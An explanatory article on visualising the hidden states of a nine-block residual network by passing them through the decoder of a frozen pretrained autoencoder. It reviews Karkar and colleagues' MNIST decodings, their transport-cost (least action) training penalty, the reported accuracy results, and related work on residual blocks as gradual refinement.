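# Decoding a residual network's blocks through a pretrained autoencoder

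## Residual networks, autoencoders and the problem of seeing a hidden layer

A residual network is a neural network made of blocks, each of which computes a change to its input, adds it to the input and passes on the result. Such networks are common in image recognition. It is hard to see what happens to an image between the first and last blocks because the intermediate results are long lists of numbers, not pictures. One way to turn them into pictures is to use the decoder of an autoencoder, a network trained to turn images into lists of numbers and back again. Karkar, Ayed and colleagues described this method in an appendix to *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks* (2020) and tried it on handwritten digits.

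Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a particular input is the layer's activation. In an image classifier, the first list is the image itself. A handwritten seven from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, and anyone can recognize the seven when those 784 numbers are displayed as an image. In the MNIST network of Karkar and colleagues, two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) turn the 784 numbers into 32 grids of 14 by 14, or 6,272 numbers. Nine residual blocks follow, and each also outputs 6,272 numbers.

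Reading one of these lists tells a person almost nothing, because nobody decided what the 4,000th number should measure. Training adjusted the weights until the later layers could use the list as a whole. A network trained from a different random start would generally produce different numbers for the same seven and might classify it just as well.

Hidden states can be plotted directly when they have two dimensions rather than 6,272. Karkar and colleagues also trained a nine-block network on points in a plane that form two concentric rings, and plotted the points after the first, fifth and ninth blocks.

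### The residual block

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced residual blocks to make very deep networks easier to train. An ordinary layer replaces its input with something new. A residual block adds something to it:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state after $k$ blocks, so $x_0$ is the input to the first block. The function $v_k$ is a small network inside the block, typically a couple of convolutional layers with simple nonlinear operations before them. Its output $v_k(x_k)$, the displacement, is the change the block adds to the state. The displacement must have as many numbers as the state so that the two can be added. If $v_k$ outputs only zeros, the block passes its input through unchanged. He and colleagues reasoned that it would be easier for layers to learn a correction to their input than the whole output,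 and they trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Take a state of two numbers, $x_0 = (1, 2)$, and three blocks with made-up rules:

| Block | Displacement for a state $(a, b)$ | Displacement here | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $(b/2,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(2,\ 2)$ |
| Second | $(0,\ -a/2)$ | $(0,\ -1)$ | $(2,\ 1)$ |
| Third | $(a/10,\ -b/10)$ | $(0.2,\ -0.1)$ | $(2.2,\ 0.9)$ |

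The final state is the starting point plus the three displacements. Suppose a final classifier outputs "seven" whenever the first number is larger than the second. The input starts on the wrong side of the decision boundary, reaches it after the first block, crosses it in the second, and moves a little further in the third. Dividing the length of each displacement by the length of the state it is added to gives about 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10. This ratio is the usual measure of how much a block changes its input.

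### The comparison with a moving particle

The table reads naturally as the track of a particle, and there is a standard way to make the comparison precise. A differential equation $dx/dt = v(x, t)$ gives the velocity of a particle at every place and time. To trace the path on a computer, one takes the velocity at the current position, moves in a straight line for a short time $\Delta t$, and then looks up the velocity again:

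$$x(t + \Delta t) \approx x(t) + \Delta t \cdot v(x(t), t)$$

This is the forward Euler scheme. Liu and Theodorou (2019) point out in *Deep Learning Theory Review* that with $\Delta t = 1$ it has exactly the form of a residual block. The scheme is more accurate with shorter steps. If a particle starts at 1 and its velocity always equals its position, it reaches about 2.718 after one unit of time. One Euler step puts it at 2, two half-steps at 2.25 and ten steps of 0.1 at 2.59.

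For a finite network, though, the differential equation is only an analogy. The Euler scheme uses steps to approximate a given curve, but a trained network has only the steps, which may not follow any smooth curve. In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) scale each displacement by $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of blocks, and bound the distance between the network's states and the solution of a matching differential equation. The bound is tight, and it need not shrink as blocks are added unless neighbouring blocks compute similar functions.

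In one example from Sander and colleagues, the weight in successive blocks alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, and each block adds $1/N$ times the square of its weight. Every block then adds $1/N$, so a state that starts at 0 ends at 1 after $N$ blocks. A smooth curve between the blocks has to carry the weight from $+1$ to $-1$ through zero, where the velocity is also zero, so the particle on that curve only reaches $1/3$. The gap of $2/3$ stays the same however many blocks there are. They also show a 300-layer network in which the paths of different inputs cross. Solutions of a well-behaved differential equation cannot cross, because two particles in the same place at the same time would have to move together from then on.

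The positive results mostly concern networks of increasing depth. Sander and colleagues prove that a network with linear blocks approaches a differential equation if neighbouring weights start out close together and the initial loss is small. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) gives a similar result for networks whose blocks all start from the same weights. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) notes that practitioners do not initialise networks this way, and derives another limit, also a differential equation, for blocks with independent random weights. According to *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026), the error falls at a rate of $1/L + \sqrt{D}/\sqrt{ML}$, with $L$ blocks, $D$ numbers in the state and $M$ units inside each block. This rate gives little reason to expect a close match with nine blocks and $D$ in the thousands.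 We can still speak of an image "moving" through a nine-block network, but nothing guarantees a meaningful path between one state and the next.

### Do blocks refine a representation gradually?

There is decent evidence that most blocks don't rebuild the representation from scratch. If every block did, neighbouring pictures might be unrelated, and a picture of each state would be of limited use.

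The main source is Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Their argument starts from the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the number that training tries to make small. For a short displacement,

$$\mathcal{L}(x_k + v_k(x_k)) \approx \mathcal{L}(x_k) + v_k(x_k)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_k)$$

where $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore favours displacements that point against the gradient, which would make each block a small step towards a better answer. The approximation fails for long displacements, so whether the argument applies to a given block is an empirical matter.

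Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of their four architectures, with ten blocks and every state the same size, is close to the one that Karkar and colleagues use. In that network the first few blocks changed the state a lot, by up to twice its length, and the displacements then shrank relative to the state from block to block. Removing the first block from the trained network wrecked its accuracy, while removing most of the later ones hardly mattered. The displacements did point against the gradient on average, especially in later blocks, and accuracy rose gradually when they attached the classifier after successive blocks. "Refinement" is thus a fair word for what the later blocks of such a network do, but a poor one for what the first does.

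*On Residual Networks Learning a Perturbation from Identity* (Hauser, 2019) measured the ratio of displacement to state on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in networks with three sections of 2 to 100 blocks each. The average ratio fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. It reached 0.1, Hauser's threshold for a small change, only at 32 to 40 blocks per section on MNIST and 34 to 48 on CIFAR-10. A nine-block network has far fewer, so its steps are probably not small in this sense. However, Karkar and colleagues start training from very small weights, which keeps displacements down, so Hauser's numbers may not apply to their network. The displacements in Hauser's networks also did not always shrink with depth, since in the third section the blocks at both ends moved the state more than those in the middle.

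In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a student project, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) followed individual channels, the grids that make up a layer's output, through successive blocks of a 50-layer network and looked up which photographs activated them most strongly. For one channel, tandem bicycles appeared in one of the top nine photographs after the first of three blocks, in six after the second and in all nine after the third. They picked that channel because it was striking, but randomly chosen channels often became somewhat more selective too.

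Later work limits the finding. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, compared how strongly each channel of a block's output responds to two patterns: the one its input responds to most strongly and the one the block itself contributes. Some channels carried the input through, some mixed the two, and some overwrote the input. Blocks that change the size of the grids mostly overwrote it. A network with states of constant size has no such blocks, but the last block of ResNet18 also overwrote nearly everything, even though it does not change the grid size.

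Wang, Wei and Li (2026) point out in *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks* that ordinary training scores only the final output, so an intermediate state need not be closer to the target than the one before it. Their clearest case is a 24-layer vision transformer, an image classifier that also uses residual connections, trained on ImageNet. They fed its intermediate states to the final classifier and got 0.19% accuracy after layer 16, 12% after layer 20, 49% after layer 22 and 77% at the end. When they trained every layer to predict through the same classifier, accuracy was already 42% after layer 2. The low figures for ordinary training may understate what the earlier states contain, because the classifier had learned only from final states and an earlier state may hold the same information in a form it cannot use. They also found that accuracy generally did rise with depth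 in ordinary ResNets on smaller datasets.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) lists gradual refinement as one of two compatible hypotheses about what language transformers do. The other is that separate components do specialised jobs. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) draws on earlier experiments in which intermediate states already gave rough predictions that later layers mostly refined. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), those predictions become meaningful only from around the middle of the network.

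It is therefore reasonable to expect a short image network with states of constant size to make one or a few large changes at the start and smaller ones after that. These measurements give the length of a step and its effect on accuracy, but they don't show what about the seven has changed.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$, and the decoder $D$ turns that list back into an image. Training needs no labels, because the correct output is the input. A common choice of reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the two, pixel by pixel, averaged over the $n$ training images:

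$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert D(\varphi(x^{(i)})) - x^{(i)} \rVert^2$$

The encoder's outputs lie in the latent space. The encoder maps real images to only part of this space, called the encoded set, and the decoder was trained only on points in that set.

Many autoencoders compress their input. An encoder might turn 784 pixel values into 30 numbers, and the decoder can only succeed if those 30 capture what varies between digits. The encoder in the MNIST classifier of Karkar and colleagues instead expands 784 numbers to 6,272. Expansion makes reconstruction easier because there is room to copy every pixel, so a low loss is weak evidence that the encoder has picked out anything important about digits. Images with 784 degrees of freedom also cannot fill a space of 6,272 dimensions, just as a line cannot fill a plane, so the encoded images form a very thin set within that space.

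As a toy example, suppose the "image" is a single number $a$ and the encoder maps it to the pair $(a, 2a)$, so the encoded images form a line in the plane. One decoder could return the first number of the pair, and another could return half of the second. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction loss. But given the pair $(1, 4)$, which is not on the line, the first decoder returns 1 and the second returns 2.

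A decoder turns any point in its latent space into an image. Residual blocks keep the number of dimensions fixed, so if the first block takes its input from a pretrained autoencoder's encoder, every later state has the right shape for that autoencoder's decoder. Karkar and colleagues build their classifier this way and keep the encoder fixed while training the rest. They can then ask what picture the state $x_k$ after $k$ blocks corresponds to, which is not apparent from its 6,272 numbers.

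## How the classifier and the autoencoder share one encoder

The method needs two rounds of training, one on images alone and one on images with labels. The steps are:

1. Train an encoder $\varphi$ and a decoder $D$ together to reconstruct images.
2. Freeze $\varphi$, so that later training cannot change it, and set $D$ aside.
3. Place $K$ residual blocks after $\varphi$, followed by a classifier head $F$, a small network that turns the last state into a score for each class.
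4. Train the blocks and $F$ on labelled images.
5. For an image $x$ of interest, compute $x_0 = \varphi(x)$ and run the blocks to get $x_1$ to $x_K$.
6. Give every state to $D$ and display $x, D(x_0), D(x_1), \dots, D(x_K)$ in a row.

In pseudocode, with `v[k]` for the small network inside a block:

```
# Round 1: images only
for each batch x:
    adjust phi and D to reduce ||D(phi(x)) - x||^2

freeze phi and D

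# Round 2: images x with labels y
for each batch (x, y):
    z = phi(x)
    for k = 0 to K-1:
        z = z + v[k](z)
    adjust v[0], ..., v[K-1] and F to reduce loss(F(z), y)

# Decoding one image x
z = phi(x)
strip = [x, D(z)]
for k = 0 to K-1:
    z = z + v[k](z)
    append D(z) to strip
```

With nine blocks, the strip has eleven pictures: the original, the decoding of the encoder's output, and one decoding per block.

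The second round of training doesn't use the decoder, so deleting it after the first round would leave the finished classifier exactly the same. Producing the pictures therefore doesn't affect the network. But label training has no term that keeps the states decodable, so later states may leave the encoded set.

The MNIST blocks start with very small weights, so before the second round every state is close to $x_0$, and the strip is the original followed by ten nearly identical pictures. Any larger differences between those ten in the finished network come from training on labels.

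### The three parts of the classifier

Karkar and colleagues write the whole classifier as $F \circ T \circ \varphi$, where $T$ is all the residual blocks run in order. An image goes through the encoder $\varphi$ first, then $T$, then $F$. The encoder changes the number of dimensions. On this view, $T$ is meant to move the encoded images within the new space to places where $F$ can classify them correctly.

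How far $T$ has to move them depends on how much of the classification $F$ can do by itself. In the MNIST network, $F$ consists of two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, with a nonlinear step between them. Such a network can classify most MNIST digits without any residual blocks in front of it. So if the pictures in a strip hardly change, the head $F$ may be doing much of the classification. A head with a single linear layer would leave more for the blocks to do, and might well produce a strip that changes more from the same digits.

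The shapes in the main MNIST network, with a matching decoder added, are as follows.

| Part | Input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder $\varphi$: two convolutional layers | 1×28×28 (784 numbers) | 32×14×14 (6,272 numbers) | Images |
| Each of nine blocks: two convolutional layers | 32×14×14 | 32×14×14 | Labelled images |
| Head $F$: two fully connected layers | 6,272 numbers | 10 scores | Labelled images |
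| Decoder $D$ | 32×14×14 | 1×28×28 | Images |

The appendix on the decodings does not give the autoencoder's shape. It is probably the shape in the table, because the appendix calls the decoded networks "ResNet9", the paper's name for its nine-block networks, and the penalised one was trained with the same settings as in the main MNIST experiment. If the autoencoder instead compressed each digit to, say, 30 numbers, the blocks would have to work on 30 numbers, and the classifier would be a rather different network.

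The table also helps in interpreting the early pictures of a strip. The standard residual block in *Residual Networks (ResNet)*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, applies two 3 by 3 filters in a row, which together cover 5 by 5 cells of a grid. If the MNIST blocks use this standard size, the first block computes each part of its displacement from a 5 by 5 patch of a 14 by 14 grid, so it can respond to the corner of a seven but cannot compare the top of the digit with the bottom. Each further block extends the reach by two cells in every direction, so opposite corners of the grid can influence each other only after seven blocks. A change in the first decoded picture must then come from local features of the digit, while a change in the last can depend on the whole digit.

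### Why every state must have the same shape

The decoder accepts only 32 grids of 14 by 14, and the MNIST blocks keep that shape. A common design halves the width and height of the grids partway through the network and increases their number. If a block in the MNIST network turned 32 grids of 14 by 14 into 128 grids of 7 by 7, the new state would still contain 6,272 numbers, but the decoder could not use it because the numbers would be arranged differently. Reshaping them into 32 larger grids would put most values in the wrong positions for the decoder.

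Even the right arrangement would not be enough if the numbers changed their roles. Suppose an ordinary layer, without the addition, put the same 32 grids in a different order. No information would be lost and the next layer could learn to work with the new order, but $D$ would treat each grid as if it were another one and output a meaningless picture. In a residual network, the state after $k$ blocks is

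$$x_k = x_0 + v_0(x_0) + v_1(x_1) + \dots + v_{k-1}(x_{k-1})$$

so the encoder's output is still there as one term of the sum. As long as the displacements are short compared with $x_0$, each number keeps roughly the role it had when the decoder was trained. Residual blocks can reorder the grids too, but only by adding a displacement that cancels the old values and puts new ones in their place, and that displacement would be long.

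Dive into Deep Learning describes a block that applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the sum of its input and displacement. If the encoder's output includes negative numbers, such a block sets them to zero even when its displacement is zero, and the decoded picture may change. The MNIST blocks avoid this by placing each ReLU inside $v_k$, before a convolutional layer. The sum then passes to the next block as it is, so a zero displacement leaves the picture unchanged.

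### Why the encoder must stay frozen

The decoder learned to undo one particular encoder. If training on labels changes that encoder, the decoder no longer matches it, and the first decoded picture is already wrong before any block is applied.

For example, with the one-number "images" from the previous section, the encoder maps $a$ to $(a, 2a)$ and the decoder returns the first number of the pair. If label training changes the encoder so that it maps $a$ to $(3a, 2a)$, an input of 5 becomes $(15, 10)$, and the decoder returns 15 instead of 5. The classifier can be just as accurate as before, because the blocks and the head have adjusted to the new pairs, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

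An encoder trained on labels could also discard whatever the labels don't require, such as the slant of a seven. A frozen encoder keeps at least what $D$ can recover from it, so the strip starts with a recognizable picture of the individual digit, slant included.

Freezing the encoder also allows comparisons between networks. Two classifiers built on the same frozen encoder start from the same $x_0$ for a given image, and the same $D$ decodes both, so differences between their strips come from the blocks. Their displacement lengths are comparable for the same reason. If the encoder were trainable, training could shrink every state by a factor of ten and adjust the blocks and the head to compensate. The displacements would then be ten times shorter, although nothing of interest had changed.

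If the encoder contains batch normalization, freezing it requires fixing the running averages in those layers as well as the weights. The layers use these averages, collected during training, to rescale their inputs, and software usually keeps updating them unless this is turned off. The encoder's output for the same image would then change even though its weights are fixed.

### Reading the strip from the right starting point

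The natural comparison is between the original image and the pictures that follow it. This comparison is misleading, because the autoencoder makes errors of its own. It may blur an edge or drop a thin stroke, and those errors are present in $D(x_0)$ before the first block has done anything. The difference between a later picture and the original splits into two parts:

$$D(x_k) - x = \big[D(x_k) - D(x_0)\big] + \big[D(x_0) - x\big]$$

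Only the first bracket concerns the blocks. Suppose a pixel in the crossbar of a seven has brightness 0.9 in the original, 0.6 in $D(x_0)$ and 0.5 in $D(x_1)$. The autoencoder accounts for 0.3 of the total loss of 0.4, and the first block for 0.1. Comparing $D(x_1)$ with the original would wrongly attribute the whole loss to the block. The baseline for the blocks is therefore $D(x_0)$, and the original is useful mainly for judging how good the autoencoder is.

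Using $D(x_0)$ as the baseline doesn't remove the decoder's errors from the rest of the strip. If the decoder makes different errors on $x_5$ than on $x_0$, the first bracket contains the change in error as well as the effect of the blocks.

### Decoding a state and decoding a displacement

The pictures in the strip are decoded states. Decoding a single block's displacement $v_k(x_k)$, written $v_k$ for short, gives an image $D(v_k)$ with no clear meaning, so it doesn't reliably show what the block contributes. The decoder outputs an image only because the displacement has the right shape.

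Decoders for grey images often end with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the state is one number, the decoder outputs a single pixel $D(z) = \sigma(z)$, and a block adds 2 to the state. The table gives the result for two starting states.

| State before the block | Pixel before | Pixel after | Change in the pixel | $D(v_k)$ |
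|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The same displacement turns a dark pixel bright in one case and barely changes a nearly white pixel in the other. Decoding the displacement by itself gives 0.88 both times, which matches neither change. If a block does nothing, its displacement is 0, which decodes to 0.5, so the "picture of the change" would be mid-grey even though nothing changed.

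What goes wrong is that $D$ learned to decode states, and a displacement is the difference between two states. The effect of a displacement on the picture depends on where the displacement starts. For a short one, the effect is approximately

$$D(x_k + v_k) - D(x_k) \approx J_D(x_k)\, v_k$$

where $J_D(x_k)$, the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the state. For a nonlinear decoder these rates vary from one state to another. For a linear decoder, $D(z) = Wz + b$ with a fixed matrix $W$ and a fixed image $b$, they are the same everywhere. The change in the picture is then $Wv_k$ whatever the state, and the contributions of different blocks simply add up.

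With a nonlinear decoder, the sensible image of a block's contribution is the difference between neighbouring pictures, $D(x_{k+1}) - D(x_k)$. These difference images also add up along the strip to $D(x_K) - D(x_0)$, because each intermediate picture is added once and subtracted once. However, each difference image depends on the state the block acts on, as well as on the displacement it adds. If the first four blocks had moved the digit elsewhere, the fifth difference image would generally look different, even if the fifth block had added exactly the same displacement.

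### What the construction costs

The biggest drawback is that the classifier has to be built for the method. The first layers of an existing classifier usually never belonged to an autoencoder. Training a second classifier on a frozen encoder produces images that show how the second classifier works, which may differ from how the first one does. If the existing network keeps one shape throughout, a partial workaround is to treat its first layers as a frozen encoder and train a decoder for them afterwards. But those layers learned from labels and may have discarded details that no decoder can restore.

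In most image classifiers, the shape of the data changes between some blocks. Where the number of channels changes, Dive into Deep Learning adds a 1×1 convolution that converts the input to the new shape so that the addition still works. The decoder has no such conversion. Karkar and colleagues note that many modern networks fit their description if the dimension change $\varphi$ and the movement $T$ are repeated, giving something like $F \circ T_2 \circ \varphi_2 \circ T_1 \circ \varphi_1$. A decoder trained with $\varphi_1$ can decode the states inside $T_1$, but the states inside $T_2$ lie in a different space and would need another decoder.

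Karkar and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models that preserve dimension, as single-shape networks do, remain competitive classifiers. Their own results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, are mixed. A nine-block single-shape network averaged 72.3% accuracy over ten runs. ResNeXt-50, a much larger network that changes shape between stages, averaged 73.0%, a gap well within the uncertainty of the larger network's score. When training also penalised long displacements, the single-shape network barely improved, to 72.4%, while ResNeXt-50 reached 76.1%. The two networks differ in size and many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to shape alone. These figures also don't measure the effect of a pretrained encoder, since the paper describes pretraining only for the MNIST decodings.

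The frozen encoder could also lower accuracy because reconstruction loss counts every pixel equally, whereas a classifier may depend on very few of them. For example, the stroke that closes the top of a nine and distinguishes it from a four covers only a handful of pixels. Losing this stroke raises the reconstruction loss only slightly, but training on labels can't recover it, because the blocks receive only the encoder's output.

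This danger is greatest when the encoder compresses its input. An encoder that expands its input, like the one in the MNIST network, can keep nearly everything, and the blocks after it can still learn the features needed to predict the labels. But the larger space also gives the later states more directions in which to leave the encoded set. On MNIST, at least, the frozen encoder did little harm to accuracy, since the ordinary network in the appendix classified 99.4% of the test digits correctly.

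## The MNIST experiment and the effect of penalising movement

Karkar and colleagues decoded two MNIST classifiers, each with nine residual blocks after the frozen encoder of a pretrained autoencoder. The first, an ordinary residual network, classifies 99.4% of the test digits correctly. The second, a LAP-ResNet (LAP stands for least action principle), is trained to solve the same task with short displacements and reaches 99.3%. The difference is about ten of the 10,000 test digits, and two training runs of the same network could easily differ by that much. The decodings of the LAP-ResNet "change much less" than those of the ordinary network.

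The appendix contains two figures, one for each network, showing the original digit, the decoding of the encoder's output and the decodings of the block outputs. It gives no measurement of the images, such as the pixel distance between $D(x_0)$ and $D(x_9)$, so "much less" is a judgement by eye. It also omits the displacement lengths in the two networks and mentions only one network of each kind.

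The authors wanted the decoded images to support their claim that a network which moves its inputs as little as the task allows will preserve the patterns in the data. For points in a plane, they could plot the movement directly, and the plots of a badly initialised network looked chaotic until they penalised movement. For MNIST, they used the decoded images instead. If a seven still decodes to much the same seven after nine blocks, the blocks have apparently kept the information that the autoencoder needs to reconstruct it.

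### Transport cost

To penalise movement, one first needs a single number for it. Karkar and colleagues add up the squared lengths of the displacements and call the sum the transport cost:

$$C = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert v_k(x_k) \rVert^2$$

The three-block example in the first section had displacements $(1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(0.2, -0.1)$, so its transport cost is $1 + 1 + 0.05 = 2.05$.

Because the transport cost squares each block's displacement, one long step adds more to it than several short steps covering the same distance. Moving a state a distance of 9 in a single block adds 81, while nine steps of length 1 in a straight line add only 9 in total. A network with a low transport cost therefore moves its states a short way overall, or spreads the movement evenly over the blocks, or both. Detours also increase the transport cost. If a block undoes the previous block's displacement, both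 displacements count, even though the state ends up where it started.

In the comparison with a moving particle, displacement corresponds to velocity, and the sum of squared velocities corresponds to kinetic energy. The name "least action" comes from physics, where a principle of this kind singles out the path a system takes between two configurations. The mathematics comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving a distribution of mass into another shape as efficiently as possible. The standard problem fixes the final shape in advance, but a classifier can use any arrangement of final states that the head $F$ can classify correctly. The problem is then to find the arrangement that can be reached most efficiently, and the most efficient way to reach it.

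### How a LAP-ResNet learns

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of the blocks and the head, $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the classification loss, and $C(\theta)$ for the transport cost summed over the training images. The ideal network solves

$$\min_\theta C(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = 0$$

This puts the task first: among all the networks that classify the training data perfectly, choose one with the lowest cost. Gradient descent can't enforce such a constraint directly, so Karkar and colleagues rewrite the problem as

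$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda > 0} \; C(\theta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

If the loss is above zero, a larger $\lambda$ makes the whole expression as large as one likes, so the minimum can only lie where the loss is zero. The training algorithm approximates this by alternating between the weights and $\lambda$:

1. Choose a starting value $\lambda_0$ and random starting weights.
2. Take $s$ steps of gradient descent on $C(\theta)/\lambda_i + \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, each on one batch of images.
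3. Set $\lambda_{i+1} = \lambda_i + \tau \mathcal{L}(\theta_{i+1})$, where $\tau$ is a fixed step size and $\theta_{i+1}$ are the new weights.
4. Go back to step 2 until training has converged.

Step 2 uses the earlier objective divided by $\lambda_i$. The division does not move the minimum, and the authors found it more stable in practice. It also makes the algorithm easier to understand, since the classification loss always has weight 1 and the transport cost has weight $1/\lambda_i$.

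The decoded LAP-ResNet used $\lambda_0 = 5$, $\tau = 1$ and $s = 5$. The table shows the first few rounds with made-up losses.

| Batches so far | Loss | $\lambda$ | Weight of the transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 0.11 |

Since the loss is never negative, $\lambda$ never falls and the penalty can only get weaker. It weakens quickly while the network still makes many mistakes and hardly at all once the loss is close to zero. On a difficult task the loss stays high for longer, so the network gets more freedom to move its states. The authors therefore say that the method adapts to the task.

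Karkar and colleagues also tried a simpler version that minimises $\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda C(\theta)$ with a constant $\lambda$. Here a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty on the transport cost $C$, the opposite of its effect in the adaptive algorithm.

### Movement and accuracy

The case for penalising movement began with an experiment in which Karkar and colleagues trained nine-block networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from random starting weights of different kinds and sizes. They plotted each network's transport cost on the test images against its test accuracy. On both datasets, networks with a higher transport cost tended to be less accurate, and Karkar and colleagues call the negative correlation strong.

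A correlation across initialisations does not establish the cause. Large starting weights produce long displacements, but they can also make a network harder to train for other reasons. The authors suspect that displacements change little during training, in which case the starting weights would largely determine the cost. A better test is to keep the initialisation fixed and add the penalty.

The first test used two concentric rings. The network has nine blocks followed by a linear classifier that stays fixed during training. No straight line separates the rings, so the blocks have to separate them. With good starting weights, the network classified every test point correctly. With much larger starting weights, accuracy fell to an average of 98% over 100 runs. Adding the transport cost to the loss with constant $\lambda$ raised the average to 99.7%, reducing the average number of errors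 on the 200 test points from four to less than one. The adaptive algorithm reached 99.4%.

On real images, the benefit depends heavily on the number of training examples. The figures below are averages over 50 runs for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training images | Ordinary network | LAP-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 56.4% | 70.0% |
| MNIST | 200 | 74.9% | 82.0% |
| MNIST | 300 | 83.5% | 86.2% |
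| MNIST | 400 | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| MNIST | 500 | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 26.98% | 25.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 41.55% | 42.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 70.32% | 72.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 91.49% | 91.94% |

Each run's score is its highest test accuracy at any point in training. Using the test set to choose that point inflates both networks' scores, though it doesn't obviously favour either network.

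The most striking result, a gain of almost 14 points with 100 MNIST images, may not come entirely from better generalisation. The MNIST comparison ran for 30 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the paper gives a batch size of 128 for all experiments. With 100 images, each epoch is a single batch, so the network gets only 30 weight updates. With 400 or 500 images it gets 120, and the gain disappears. Karkar and colleagues also found that the penalty speeds up the first epochs of training in a larger network on CIFAR-100. Part of the 14 points could therefore come from faster learning in a very short run. Training both networks on the same 100 images until neither improved would show whether it does.

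On CIFAR-10 with 100 images, by contrast, the penalised network does worse than the ordinary one. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the published settings may explain the difference. They are $\lambda_0 = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $s = 50$, so the transport cost starts with a weight of 10. If the small-sample runs also lasted 200 epochs of one batch each, $\lambda$ changed only three times before the last 50 steps. A loss of about 2.3, equivalent to guessing evenly among ten classes, raises $\lambda$ by 0.23 each time. Unless the loss was higher than that, the weight never fell below about 1.2. A constant weight of 0.2 gave 27.53% accuracy, slightly better than the ordinary network, so the adaptive penalty was probably too strong for too long. With all 50,000 images, the same settings allow more than 1,500 changes to $\lambda$, and the adaptive version did better than the constant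 one, which at 91.36% was no better than having no penalty.

In seminar slides from 2020, Karkar and colleagues conclude that the method helps especially with small datasets, bad initialisations and large networks that overfit. In their further tests on the rings, the penalty helped with a small dataset whether or not the blocks contained batch normalisation, but it helped with a very deep network or a bad initialisation only when they did.

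| Rings task | Ordinary, without batch norm. | LAP-ResNet, without | Ordinary, with | LAP-ResNet, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 76.6% | 82.1% | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| 100 blocks | 89.1% | 75.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Large starting weights | 90.2% | 79.1% | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| 50 data points | 88.2% | 95.8% | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Without batch normalization, the penalty lowered the accuracy of the 100-block network by 13 points and that of the badly initialised one by 11. This may be because the displacements in these networks start out so long that the transport cost far outweighs the classification loss. The penalty's weight again starts at 10 in these runs. In the badly initialised network, a constant weight of 0.04 barely reduced accuracy (89.7%), which fits this explanation. But with 100 blocks, a constant weight of only 0.09 gave 69.7%, worse than the adaptive algorithm, so the high starting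 weight can't be the only cause.

The blocks of the MNIST network contain batch normalization, so the decoded LAP-ResNet is a kind of network in which the penalty tends to work well. However, it reached its 99.3% accuracy after training on the full training set, where the penalty brings no benefit. The two sets of decodings therefore come from networks that are about equally accurate but differ in how far they move their inputs. They can't show why the penalty helps with 100 images, because neither network was trained on so few.

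### What the penalty alone implies for the pictures

A short calculation shows that a network with a low transport cost cannot move its states far, and that a short movement can change the decoded picture only by a limited amount.

The total movement from the encoder's output to the last state is the sum of the displacements. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so

$$\lVert x_K - x_0 \rVert \le \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert v_k(x_k) \rVert$$

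The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of a sum of $K$ numbers by $K$ times the sum of their squares. Applied to the $K$ lengths on the right, it gives

$$\lVert x_K - x_0 \rVert \le \sqrt{K \cdot C}$$

In the three-block example, the state moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(2.2, 0.9)$, a distance of 1.63. The bound is $\sqrt{3 \times 2.05} \approx 2.48$. The distance would equal the bound if all three displacements had the same length and direction.

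Now suppose that the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, which means that two states at a distance $d$ always decode to images at a distance of at most $Ld$. Then

$$\lVert D(x_K) - D(x_0) \rVert \le L\sqrt{K \cdot C}$$

With nine blocks, the right-hand side is $3L\sqrt{C}$. The same argument limits the change in the picture after $k$ blocks to $L\sqrt{k \cdot C}$, so every picture in the strip has a limit. If the penalty reduces a digit's transport cost by a factor of 100, the limit on how much its picture can change falls by a factor of 10, whatever the blocks have learned.

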